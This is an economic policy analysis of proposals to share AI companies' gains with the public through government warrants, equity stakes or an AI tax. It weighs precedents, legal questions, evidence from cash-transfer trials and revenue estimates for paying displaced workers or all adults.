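Imagine an AI company worth $1 trillion, with 1 billion shares at $1,000 each. The government holds warrants on 50 million new shares at a strike price of $3,000. If the shares rise to $2,500, the warrants pay nothing, because the right to buy at $3,000 is useless when anyone can buy for $2,500.

If the shares rise to $6,000, the government can buy 50 million new shares at half price, paying $150 billion. That payment raises the company's value from $6 trillion to $6.15 trillion, split among 1.05 billion shares, so each share is worth about $5,857. The government paid $3,000 a share, so it gains about $2,857 a share, or $143 billion in all. The gain would be $150 billion if the shares stayed at $6,000, but issuing new shares at half price dilutes the old ones.

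With *N* existing shares, *M* warrants, a strike price of *K* and a share price of *P* before the government uses the warrants, the gain is

*M* × (*P* − *K*) × *N* ÷ (*N* + *M*)

when *P* is above *K*, and zero otherwise. (If investors had already allowed for the dilution when they paid $6,000, the gain would be the full $150 billion.) The government wouldn't need to find $150 billion in cash. Many warrants let the holder take the gain in shares, so the company could simply hand over about 24 million of them.

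| Share price | 50 million warrants, if used at that price | 50 million new shares, given free |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | nothing | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | nothing | $48 billion |
| $2,500 | nothing | $119 billion |
| $6,000 | $143 billion | $286 billion |
| $20,000 | $810 billion | $952 billion |

At $6,000, the other owners give up 2.4% of a company that is worth six times as much as before. They give up nothing at $2,500, whereas free shares would have cost them $119 billion.

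The warrants still have a price today, since investors will pay for a chance of a large gain. The usual way to estimate it is the Black–Scholes formula, which depends mainly on how much the share price moves and how long the warrant lasts. If the share price typically moves by about 50% a year, interest rates are 4% and the warrants last five years, they are worth about $190 each. All 50 million would be worth about $9 billion, or just under 1% of the company's value. Ten-year warrants would be worth about $20 billion.

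### Whether the money would come when people needed it

The warrants would pay if the companies' share prices rose high enough, whatever the reason. Bores writes that they would pay only if the companies were "wildly successful at replacing human labor", but a company might also become very valuable by helping chemists find new drugs, without anyone losing a job. That would do little harm, because the government would just have money before it needed it. It would be much worse if many people lost their jobs while share prices stayed low, because the warrants wouldn't pay.

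Suppose AI replaces 5 million workers and saves their employers $400 billion a year. If AI developers can charge enough to keep half of that as profit, and investors value them at 20 times their annual profit, the developers are worth $4 trillion. But suppose several developers offer equally good models and undercut one another until they charge a total of $40 billion a year and make a profit of $4 billion. At the same multiple, they are worth $80 billion, and the warrants are probably worthless even though the same 5 million people are out of work.

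In the second case, employers keep $360 billion of the savings. The government holds no warrants on employers such as banks and supermarkets, but it already takes 21% of their profits through the corporate income tax, which would raise up to $76 billion a year if all the savings stayed in profits. If employers also compete and pass the savings on to customers, the corporate tax would also raise little, and a broad consumption tax would raise more.

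Open-weight models would have a similar effect. An employer that ran one on rented computers would pay a good deal to the computers' owner but nothing to the developer. Warrants on chipmakers and cloud companies, as well as on model developers, would give the public a stake in some of that business. Congress could hardly force a Chinese developer to issue shares to the US Treasury, but a token tax based on the customer's location would at least reach the developer's American sales.

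Investors don't know who will keep the profits. *Frontier AI Economics*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, describes the range of outcomes for the leading model developers as still fairly wide and expresses doubt that their private valuations reflect this. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) notes that shares in SpaceX, which owns an AI business, fell sharply within weeks of their first public sale, and that people question whether the leading labs will ever be sustainably profitable.

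Share prices also reflect what investors expect, so they could soar years before the layoffs and collapse before the first dividend payment. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Intel lost 60% of its market value between June and November 2026, although its data-centre revenue was up 78% in the last quarter. The government should therefore use its warrants when they are valuable and save the proceeds, even if no trigger is expected soon.

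### What earlier stakes earned

Chrysler is the closest precedent for Bores's plan. In 1980 the government guaranteed loans to the failing carmaker and received warrants on 14.4 million shares at $13 each, above the market price at the time. Chrysler recovered and repaid the loans seven years early. The company wanted the government to give up the warrants, but the Treasury auctioned them in 1983 and Chrysler bought them. *Evaluating a new tool*, Datta's analysis for Employ America, puts the government's profit at about $300 million. Datta quotes William Green, a Republican congressman who saw "no reason for surrendering a penny of it".

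AI companies would presumably make the same request. They would grant the warrants when these seemed nearly worthless and start lobbying once the warrants were worth $143 billion, with far more money to spend than Chrysler had. The law creating the warrants should forbid officials to waive them.

When Congress rescued the banks in 2008, it required the Treasury to take warrants or something similar so that taxpayers would share in any recovery. Their strike price was roughly the recent share price, which made them much more generous to the government than the warrants Bores wants. Goldman Sachs repaid its $10 billion and then paid another $1.1 billion to cancel its warrants. The Treasury did less well with smaller banks. A congressional panel chaired by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, estimated that the first 11 to buy back their warrants had paid only about two-thirds of what they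 were worth. The Treasury later auctioned many of the others, including JPMorgan's, which sold for about $950 million. Auctions would suit AI warrants too, because otherwise officials would have to negotiate prices with companies they also regulate.

Shares are riskier than warrants if the government has to buy them. The federal government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its shares, according to PBS. But it was trying to save the carmaker rather than make money.

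The government's stake in Intel shows how much the value of a public stake can swing. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million of its shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. Intel had expected to receive most of the $8.9 billion anyway. Evertiq (2025) reports that $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. Phillips points out that the November value was still 2.75 times the purchase price. Selling half the shares on each date would have brought in about $43 billion.

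The Intel deal also includes a five-year warrant that lets the government buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Congress could put a similar condition on warrants in AI companies, letting the government exercise them only after a displacement trigger is met. That would make the warrants cheaper to grant, but the government couldn't cash them in during a boom and save the money for later layoffs.

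In the Chrysler and bank rescues, taxpayers took a large risk and the warrants paid them for it. The leading AI developers have not been rescued. Bores would have to argue that taxpayers face a different risk, that of having to support workers displaced by AI. This argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to an employer that replaces its staff using another company's model.

### Getting the warrants

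The simplest way for the government to obtain warrants would be to buy them. In the example, they would cost about $9 billion, and the company could refuse to sell. Datta says the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, is the only federal agency with explicit authority to provide equity capital, so Congress would have to authorise the purchase. Budget rules would treat the whole price as a grant, as if the government would never get any money back. Congress would also have to direct the proceeds to the dividend, because federal law otherwise sends such income to the Treasury's general funds. The programme would also begin by paying AI companies, which is a political drawback.

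The government could instead demand warrants in return for grants, loans or contracts, but Intel is a discouraging example. According to court documents first reported by WIRED and described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's directors recorded that they found the terms unattractive, then approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner, a shareholder, alleges that they gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear their motion to dismiss the case on 10 December.

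The suit also challenges the government's power to own the shares. The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) names Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department as defendants alongside the directors. It contends, "No law authorizes the U.S. government to acquire stock in Intel", as quoted in RealClearMarkets' *How the Federal Government Turned Intel Into a Puppet* (2026). The LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy, notes that Intel itself warned in a filing that courts or a future administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void, or voidable".

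The Commerce Department says its discretion over grants includes the power to ask for shares. Datta thinks the department could rely on broad wording in the CHIPS Act that lets it require payments from recipients and enter into "other transactions". The Council on Foreign Relations calls the shift from subsidising companies to owning them potentially illegal, because earlier governments used the same laws only for grants, loans and other incentives that didn't dilute shareholders. Whichever reading is correct, a programme meant to last decades shouldn't depend on wording this vague. The 2008 law is a better model because Congress wrote the warrants into it.

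Conditions also work only on companies that need something from the government. A developer would give up a $200 million contract before it gave away $9 billion of warrants to keep it. The government could make a stronger threat, such as refusing permission to sell AI at all, but that would probably violate the constitutional requirement to pay for property it takes. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that raisin growers were entitled to compensation for the part of their crop that the government made them hand over. It rejected the argument that they had agreed to hand it over by choosing to sell raisins.

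Congress could tax the companies and collect the tax in warrants. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, but a tax payable only in shares would resemble the requirement to hand over raisins that the Supreme Court held was a taking. Companies could also call it a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Dividing this tax that way would be absurd, because Mississippi would owe as much per person as California. Congress would probably be safer offering a choice between an ordinary business tax in cash and warrants of the same value. Companies short of cash, as the leading developers are, might prefer the warrants.

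### Writing the terms

Congress would have to choose the strike price and the expiry date together. A five-year warrant could expire before AI displaced many people. A 20-year warrant could pay without any displacement, because shares that rise 7% a year triple in about 16 years. Congress could solve the second problem by raising the strike price 7% a year, from $3,000 at the start to about $5,900 after ten years. Shares growing at an ordinary 7% a year would then never reach the strike price.

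The contract would have to adjust the strike price if the company split its shares. Without that adjustment, a ten-for-one split would cut the price of a $6,000 share to $600, and a warrant to buy at $3,000 would be worthless. The warrants should also carry over to any firm the company moves its AI business into. Large sales of new shares are another risk. If the company sold another billion shares, it could be worth $5 trillion at $2,500 a share, and the warrants would still pay nothing.

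The law should cover any firm whose AI sales pass a set threshold, because a list of today's leading developers would miss a newcomer that leads in 2032. If Congress wanted to protect the value of the public's stake against cheap or open models, the law would also need to cover chipmakers and cloud companies.

Warrants carry no votes until the holder turns them into shares, and there is little reason for Bores's programme to have votes even then. The government agreed not to take a seat on Intel's board and to generally vote with the board. It took more control at US Steel, where a "golden share" gives it a veto without ownership. Datta notes that the veto covers relocating jobs and cutting planned investment, which have little obvious connection to national security. If Congress wants to control how companies build AI, it can pass a law that applies to all of them.

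The harder decision is when to sell, because no official wants to explain why the government sold at $56 after holding out at $140. Datta recommends setting the terms of sale in advance and making the process as automatic as possible. In the bank rescue, private managers sold the shares, which kept politicians out of the daily decisions. For AI warrants, a rule could require the Treasury to exercise them within a year of the shares passing twice the strike price, then sell the shares in equal amounts over the next three years. The Treasury would miss the peak but avoid selling everything after a crash.

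### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, would give the public much larger stakes immediately. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would require the biggest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. His op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* describes the stock as far more valuable than profits, which is certainly true for companies without profits.

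The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. If all of that went to direct payments, each American would get about $1,000 a year. Some headlines misstated this as $1,000 a month, which would cost about $4 trillion a year and exhaust the fund in less than two years.

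The tax would have a low threshold. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Existing companies would have 90 days to pay, and later ones would have 90 days from when they qualified. A start-up with $190 million in these receipts would have a strong incentive to stop growing, because its owners would have to give up half the company if it took in another $10 million a year.

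The summary sets the tax at 50% of a company's outstanding equity, which leaves it unclear whether the government would own a third of the company or half. If a company with 1 billion shares issued 500 million new ones to the government, the government would own a third. To give the government half, the company would have to issue 1 billion new shares, or its shareholders would have to surrender half of theirs. Companies would also owe the fund half of any shares they issued later, including shares for employees, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*.

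Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations within the same 90 days. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the two parts could not share directors or officers, and the AI company could not own or lend to the other business. AT&T took about two years to break up in the 1980s, and telephone lines are easier to separate than a search engine is from the AI that writes its answers. A company that failed to pay would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the tax, which is a weak deterrent when the tax is hundreds of billions of dollars.

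The fund would have trouble making its payments. Axios reports that it couldn't sell its shares, and the leading AI developers don't make profits to pay dividends from. A dividend goes to every shareholder, so if the fund owned half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. Congress would need to let the fund sell some shares or borrow against them.

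Sanders's office says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses and the government wouldn't. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The annual payout would still halve if their value did.

Existing shareholders, many of them ordinary savers, would pay for the fund. Someone with $100,000 in a retirement account, 30% of it in affected companies, would lose about $15,000 and receive roughly $1,000 a year. A family of four with no savings would receive $4,000 a year and lose nothing. Sanders would presumably be happy with that trade, since rich households own most shares, but the transfer is much bigger than anything Bores proposed.

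The other difference is control. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from names supplied by Congress, would vote the fund's shares to block decisions they thought would hurt Americans. No more than four could belong to one party. Their mandate would cover worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and the fund's solvency, and these aims would often conflict. For example, voting to delay a dangerous model for the sake of public safety would reduce the fund that pays the dividend.

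### Trump's interest and Altman's offer

Donald Trump likes the general idea. In February 2025 he signed an order calling for a sovereign wealth fund, although Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, points out that an executive order cannot create one. The administration has since taken stakes in companies that produce chips and rare earths. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution", he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

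His advisers disagree about what to do with the shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts Congress created in 2025. Children generally can't withdraw that money before they turn 18, so Bessent's plan would do almost nothing for a 45-year-old who loses a job to AI next year.

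Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed that each leading American AI developer give 5% of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values OpenAI's 5% at about $42.6 billion. The proposal builds on the "Public Wealth Fund" described in a policy paper that OpenAI published in April. Fortune (2026) reported that companies would donate the shares and that some people in the industry expected them to give between 1% and 5%.

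Altman is offering more than Bores asked for. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example, five-year warrants on 5% of OpenAI, exercisable at three times its current value, would be worth about $8 billion, less than a fifth as much as the shares. The shares would also keep some value if OpenAI were only moderately successful.

But a gift from a company to its regulator needs some scrutiny. News of Altman's offer came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have its own interest in whether to limit the company's models. Axios called the talks "very preliminary" in July, and neither side has announced a deal since. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), Anthropic and the White House had not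 discussed a stake by then, although Anthropic has also suggested national funds with stakes in AI.

### The state as owner and regulator

DeHaven argues that the government can't stay neutral towards AI companies it owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and may prosecute them. Warrants would worsen this conflict as a company became more valuable, which is when it would matter most. In the example, a safety rule that cut the share price by 10% would cost the government about $2 billion at $1,000 a share. At $6,000 a share, the same 10% fall would cost it $29 billion, a fifth of everything the warrants had earned.

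The conflict could also affect competition. A free open-weight model would be good for most Americans, but it would greatly reduce the value of the government's warrants on the companies it undercut, so the government would have a reason to restrict it. Datta describes a similar conflict at Intel. The company's profitable design business might gain from selling advanced chips to China, and the government would gain as a shareholder, though both political parties have long wanted to limit such sales. China could also stop buying from Intel to put pressure on the US government, Intel's largest American shareholder.

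The government already takes 21% of these companies' profits in tax and still regulates them, which partly answers the concern about a conflict of interest. But corporate tax gives it a similar interest in every profitable company, so it gains little by favouring one, whereas a few large warrants could make up most of the dividend fund. A fixed schedule for selling the stakes, a manager with no role in regulation and identical terms for every developer would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because voters who want a bigger dividend might themselves oppose safety rules.

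Giving the government voting shares in AI companies would add to the danger, because a president whom supporters of the idea oppose could end up controlling the votes. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already weighing how to use federal stakes in companies for their own goals after the 2028 election.

Critics also worry about putting so much public money into one industry. So far the risk is small by federal standards. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* counts about $10 billion committed in exchange for stakes, most of it in Intel. But AI shares tend to fall together. Shares in the chip designers Arm and Marvell also reached records in June 2026 and had fallen 60% and 55% by November. The warrants are deliberately concentrated in AI until they pay, because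 a fund spread across the whole economy would be a poorer hedge against AI companies capturing everyone else's income. Once they have paid, there is no reason to keep the risk. Norway avoids this kind of concentration by investing its oil money in thousands of foreign companies, and the Treasury could do the same with its gains from AI.

The last worry is that public stakes would scare investors away. The Center Square quotes analysts who expect Sanders's bill to weaken American AI companies and send them offshore. The bill has rules against moving abroad to escape the tax, but they can't stop people from founding new companies in London, which they would have good reason to do if founding them in America meant losing half of each company.

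Few investors would turn down a company that has grown sixfold because Bores's warrants would take 2.4% of it. They might reasonably fear that Congress would later demand a larger stake. Bores could try to reassure them by promising that the public would claim no ownership beyond the warrants, but a later Congress could break that promise, and Sanders has already written a bill that would do so.

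## Deciding who is paid, how much and from what revenue

At today's level of AI sales, a 3% tax would raise enough to pay each American adult about $15 a year. The same money could fund nearly 200,000 apprenticeships at $20,000 each. Bores has not set the size of the payments or a rule for who gets them, and at this scale, deciding who gets them matters more.

### Everyone or displaced workers

Bores's wording suggests a payment for everyone. In his article, he promises "direct payments to Americans" and wants "all Americans" to have a stake in AI. Some reports describe a narrower plan. Semafor introduced its debate as one about a basic income "for workers displaced by the AI boom", and Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes the plan as a way to distribute wealth between AI companies and workers. The plan is easy to misread this way because the memo makes displacement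 the condition for starting payments.

Paying every adult would cost far more than paying only people displaced by AI. If AI put 10 million people out of work, enough to raise unemployment from 4% to about 10%, paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $120 billion a year. Paying the same to all 270 million or so American adults would cost $3.24 trillion, and 96% of it would go to people who hadn't been displaced. Even at that cost, each adult would get only $12,000 a year, about three-quarters of the federal poverty line for a person living alone, so the "floor to stand on" that Bores promises would be low.

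A programme for displaced workers needs a definition of who counts as displaced. If each applicant had to prove that AI caused their job loss, officials would have to judge millions of claims that are hard to prove. Congress could instead pay anyone who lost a job after the trigger was met. But even in good times, American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month, most of whom soon find other work. A sensible rule would start payments after six months without a job, when ordinary unemployment insurance usually runs out.

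That rule would cover a truck driver who can't find work, but not one who takes a new job at half the pay or an illustrator who gradually loses commissions. During the pandemic Congress extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed, who at first could qualify largely on their own word. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

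Paying only people without work also gives them a reason not to take a job. Someone who took a $30,000 job would lose $12,000 in payments, so the job would add only $18,000 to their income before tax. A payment to everyone avoids this problem because people keep it when they find work.

The best argument for paying everyone is that it would reach people who never get a first job. Unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, so a graduate who has never found work receives nothing. The clearest evidence of displacement so far is among people in their early twenties, so a programme that required a lost job would exclude many of the first people AI affects. Denmark lets new graduates who promptly join an unemployment fund draw a reduced benefit, even if they have never worked. Congress could do the same without paying every adult.

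The government could also base payments on a fall in income. Employers already report wages to the tax authorities, so it could pay people whose earnings had dropped by more than a set share, such as 30%, from their average over the previous three years. A driver whose earnings fell from $100,000 to $45,000 would qualify, and nobody would have to prove what caused the fall. But these records don't show whether someone lost work or chose to work less. They also arrive too late to help with next month's rent, so the government would need to pay an advance and correct it at tax time.

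Even a universal payment needs eligibility rules. Alaska requires 12 months' residence for its oil dividend, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). Refugees and permanent residents qualify, but people whom the state imprisoned for a felony in the previous year do not. Children get the same amount as adults. Including children in a national dividend would raise the number of recipients to about 340 million.

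### What people do with regular cash

Alaska has paid its dividend since 1982. Because nearly everyone there gets it, economists can't compare Alaskans who received the money with those who didn't. Jones and Marinescu instead compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, choosing the weights so that the average resembled Alaska before the payments began. In the years that followed, the share of Alaskans with a job was almost identical to that in the comparison group. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, higher.

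Evidence from lottery winners had suggested that Alaska's dividend would lower employment by about 1.7 percentage points, since people with extra money can afford to work less. Jones and Marinescu think local spending offset this effect. Alaskans spend their dividends in shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff, and earlier research suggests that this should raise employment by about one percentage point. This would explain why work seems to have fallen in industries that sell outside the state, where local spending doesn't help, but hardly changed in those that serve Alaskans.

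This is good evidence only that a small permanent payment doesn't make people stop working. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and about $2,000 a year since 1996. The comparison also relies on a single state, with only a few years of data from before the payments started. Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another as family sizes and payments varied, and found that people did work less. Their method leaves out the effect of local spending, so both results could be right.

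The best test of a larger payment is the trial run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit whose backers include Sam Altman. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the trial's effects on work and earnings. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The participants lived in northern Illinois and north central Texas, were 21 to 40 years old, and had household incomes of at most three times the poverty line. Their average household income was about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised it by 40%.

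Recipients worked somewhat less than the comparison group. Their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower, they worked one to two hours less a week, and they earned about $1,800 less a year. Their partners reduced their work by about as much. For every $1,000 a household received, its other income fell by about $280, leaving it about $720 better off.

Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. When they were out of work, they stayed out almost a month longer than the comparison group, but they didn't end up in better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting businesses but didn't start measurably more of them. Their well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group.

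These results are more reliable than most in this field. More than 95% of participants answered the main surveys, and the economists checked earnings against state records, which showed somewhat larger reductions in work than the surveys did. Pathways to Work, a federal clearinghouse for research on employment programmes, rates the study's design "high".

Smaller or shorter payments have generally had less effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues cite Chelsea, Massachusetts, where $400 a month for less than a year did not significantly change employment, and Baby's First Years, which gave poor mothers $333 a month for six years without changing how many worked. But in Compton, California, payments averaging $450 a month over two years moderately reduced earnings.

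A German trial that published its results in April 2025 found that people given a large payment, €1,200 a month for three years, kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group. But with only 122 recipients, the trial could easily have missed a reduction of an hour or two.

Ryan Bourne cites findings like those from OpenResearch as a reason to reject a basic income, because recipients "enjoyed more leisure" without becoming entrepreneurs or gaining lasting mental-health benefits. This is a strong objection to the claim that cash will pay for itself by making people more productive, but a weak one to insurance, which is meant to cover a loss. OpenResearch's recipients spent most of the money on everyday needs, which is what a displaced worker would need it for.

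The benefits to children are less clear. OpenResearch reported in July 2025 that parents who received the $1,000 spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. Yet Vivalt and colleagues found no measurable change in the time participants spent on childcare. The parents may have used the same hours differently or described their parenting more favourably.

The trial also showed that extra income can disqualify poor families from other help, a problem Bores's plan doesn't address. Illinois passed a law so that recipients could keep food stamps, childcare assistance and other benefits, but Texas protected only Medicaid and help with energy bills. The organisers excluded people in subsidised housing or on federal disability benefits because they could have lost more in benefits than they gained from the payments. Food stamps generally fall by about 30 cents for each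 extra dollar of countable income, so a $500 monthly dividend could cost a recipient $150 in food aid. To prevent such losses, the law would have to say that the dividend doesn't count as income for benefit programmes.

### Cash when jobs are scarce

All of these trials took place while most people who wanted a job could find one. Wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly during the OpenResearch trial. If a recipient quit a warehouse job, the warehouse may have struggled to replace them and produced less. During mass displacement, a hundred applicants might want that job, so one person leaving would barely affect total employment.

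A trial also makes people richer than they expected to be, so it isn't surprising that they take some of the gain as free time. But a worker who has lost a $60,000 salary and gets a $12,000 dividend is still $48,000 poorer and has a strong reason to look for work.

The closest thing to a test came in 2020, when Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, giving most recipients more than they had earned in their old jobs. Peter Ganong and his colleagues found that the supplement slowed the return to work only slightly. The circumstances were unusual, since many workplaces were closed and people expected them to reopen, but the finding suggests that the OpenResearch figures overstate how much a dividend would discourage work while jobs are scarce.

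Alaska's experience could overstate how much a national dividend would increase spending. Alaska's dividend comes from a fund that invests mostly outside the state, so it adds to local spending without taking money out of the local economy. A national dividend funded by a tax on AI would take money from American businesses and shareholders and give it to American households. It would increase total spending only if the recipients were more likely to spend the money than those who were taxed. That is probable in a slump, but the effect would still be smaller than Alaska's.

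A dividend could itself keep labor force participation low enough to trigger further payments. If $1,000 a month lowered participation nationally by an eighth as much as in the trial, the fall would be half a percentage point, enough to start payments under the illustrative rule. With a fixed baseline, payments might then continue long after the jobs had returned. A trigger based on unemployment would be safer, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

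### Three levels of revenue

Giving every adult $1,000 a year, rather than a month, would cost $270 billion, roughly as much as the first round of pandemic cheques in 2020. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). A 3% tax on that would raise $1.5 billion, or less than $6 per adult. Raising the full $270 billion from a 10% tax would require $2.7 trillion of AI sales. A 3% tax would require $9 trillion, more than a quarter of the American economy.

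Anthropic is now the larger seller, with revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion, a figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes from the company's filing with regulators. Together the two companies sell at an annual rate of about $131 billion. A 3% tax would raise $3.9 billion, which gives the $15 per adult. If the payments shared the revenue equally with Bores's two other purposes, worker transition and public oversight, each adult would get $5.

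The $131 billion leaves out Google, Microsoft and all other companies, whose AI sales are hard to separate from the rest of their business. Even if their combined AI sales were another $131 billion, the tax would raise only $29 per adult. The figure also overstates taxable sales in two ways, because it includes foreign customers, whom a tax based on the buyer's location wouldn't reach, and projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). A 3% tax on those nine months would have raised about $1 billion.

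AI revenue could soon be much larger. Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year were 14 times those of a year earlier. But OpenAI's have hardly changed in two months, so it's unclear when or whether the industry will grow to ten times its present size. If it does, and most people are still in work, a 3% tax would raise $39 billion a year, or about $146 per adult. A 10% tax would raise $131 billion, or $485 per adult, if the higher rate didn't reduce sales.

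Now suppose that AI revenue is ten times larger and 10 million people, who earned $70,000 on average, have lost their jobs. Each worker and their employer together paid about $10,700 a year in payroll tax, and the worker paid perhaps $6,000 in federal income tax, so the government loses about $167 billion a year. It recovers some of that because employers save $700 billion a year in salaries. If half of those savings become taxable profit, and the rest goes to AI suppliers with no taxable profit or to customers through lower prices, the 21% corporate tax brings in about $74 billion.

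| Per year | Today | AI revenue ten times larger | Ten times larger, with 10 million displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $131 billion | $1.31 trillion | $1.31 trillion |
| Raised by a 3% tax | $3.9 billion | $39 billion | $39 billion |
| Raised by a 10% tax | $13 billion | $131 billion | $131 billion |
| Wage taxes lost | none | none | $167 billion |
| Corporate tax gained from lower payrolls | none | none | $74 billion |
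| Net change with a 3% tax | $3.9 billion | $39 billion | −$54 billion |
| Net change with a 10% tax | $13 billion | $131 billion | $38 billion |

In the third case, the 3% tax doesn't replace the revenue the government has lost, so the whole dividend would come from borrowing or other taxes. A 10% tax would leave $38 billion, or about $140 per adult. Ordinary unemployment benefits, at around $12,000 per person over 26 weeks, would cost state and federal governments another $120 billion.

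These estimates are deliberately simple. If AI made the economy grow much faster, income and corporate taxes would bring in more than assumed in the table. If displaced workers found new jobs at lower pay, the government would lose less. But a small tax on AI could not fund a basic income for everyone under any plausible assumptions. Paying displaced workers $1,000 a month in the third case would cost $120 billion a year, which is the same order of magnitude as what a tax of about 10% plus some borrowing could raise.

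A large payment to everyone would need a much broader tax. In 2024 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 5% value-added tax on most goods and services would raise more than $3 trillion over ten years. That would be enough to pay every adult $1,000 a year. The tax would raise prices for the people receiving the money, but the poor would come out ahead because they spend less than the rich and would get the same dividend.

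### Gains that come once

Warrants could bring in more than the token tax, but the government can cash them in only once. According to Landymore, Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the government held warrants to buy 5% of its shares at a price based on three times that valuation, and the company became six times as valuable, the gain would be about $214 billion.

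If the government spent that money at once, each adult would get a single cheque for about $790. If it invested the money and spent 5% of it a year, as Sanders proposes for his much larger fund, each adult would get about $40 a year. It could instead pay 10 million displaced workers $1,000 a month for 21 months. This last option seems clearly the best use of a windfall, because displacement would do the most harm in the first years, before people had found other work or Congress had agreed on a permanent tax.

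### Saving before the trigger

Alaska's experience is a good argument for putting a windfall out of politicians' reach. When the state began to earn a lot of money from oil, the legislature quickly spent nearly $900 million. Voters then created a permanent fund, which was worth $65.1 billion by September 2020. The formula for payments uses average investment returns over five years, so that a bad year for oil doesn't immediately reduce them. But since 2016 politicians have often paid less than the formula would give, because they wanted the money for schools and other services.

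A token tax would take a long time to build a useful national reserve. At today's revenue, a 3% tax would bring in about $20 billion over five years. That would pay 10 million displaced workers $1,000 a month for two months. With revenue ten times larger, five years of saving would produce almost $200 billion, enough for 20 months of those payments. Divided among all adults instead, the larger sum would provide a single payment of about $730 each.

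How the government saves also matters. If it puts the money into its own bonds, as Social Security does, it owes the money to itself. The benefit is that it borrows less from everyone else in the meantime, but this disappears if Congress responds to the extra cash by spending more. A fund that bought shares and foreign bonds would hold assets that the government could sell when the payments began.

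The United States can also borrow in an emergency, as it did heavily in 2020, so a small reserve wouldn't by itself leave people without payments. Saving today's few billion dollars therefore doesn't seem the best use of them. Congress could start the tax early at a low rate, so that collection works by the time it is needed, and spend the first revenue on young people who are already struggling to find work. Once the tax brings in tens of billions, most of that revenue should go into the reserve. The warrant gains should go there from the start.

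### Retraining and apprenticeships

Bores would spend some of the money on training, which politicians of both parties like but which has often disappointed. The largest American trial randomly assigned more than 30,000 people who sought help at public job centres to different levels of service. Help from a counsellor raised earnings, but also offering money for training made no clear further difference over the next 30 months, partly because many people without the offer found training elsewhere.

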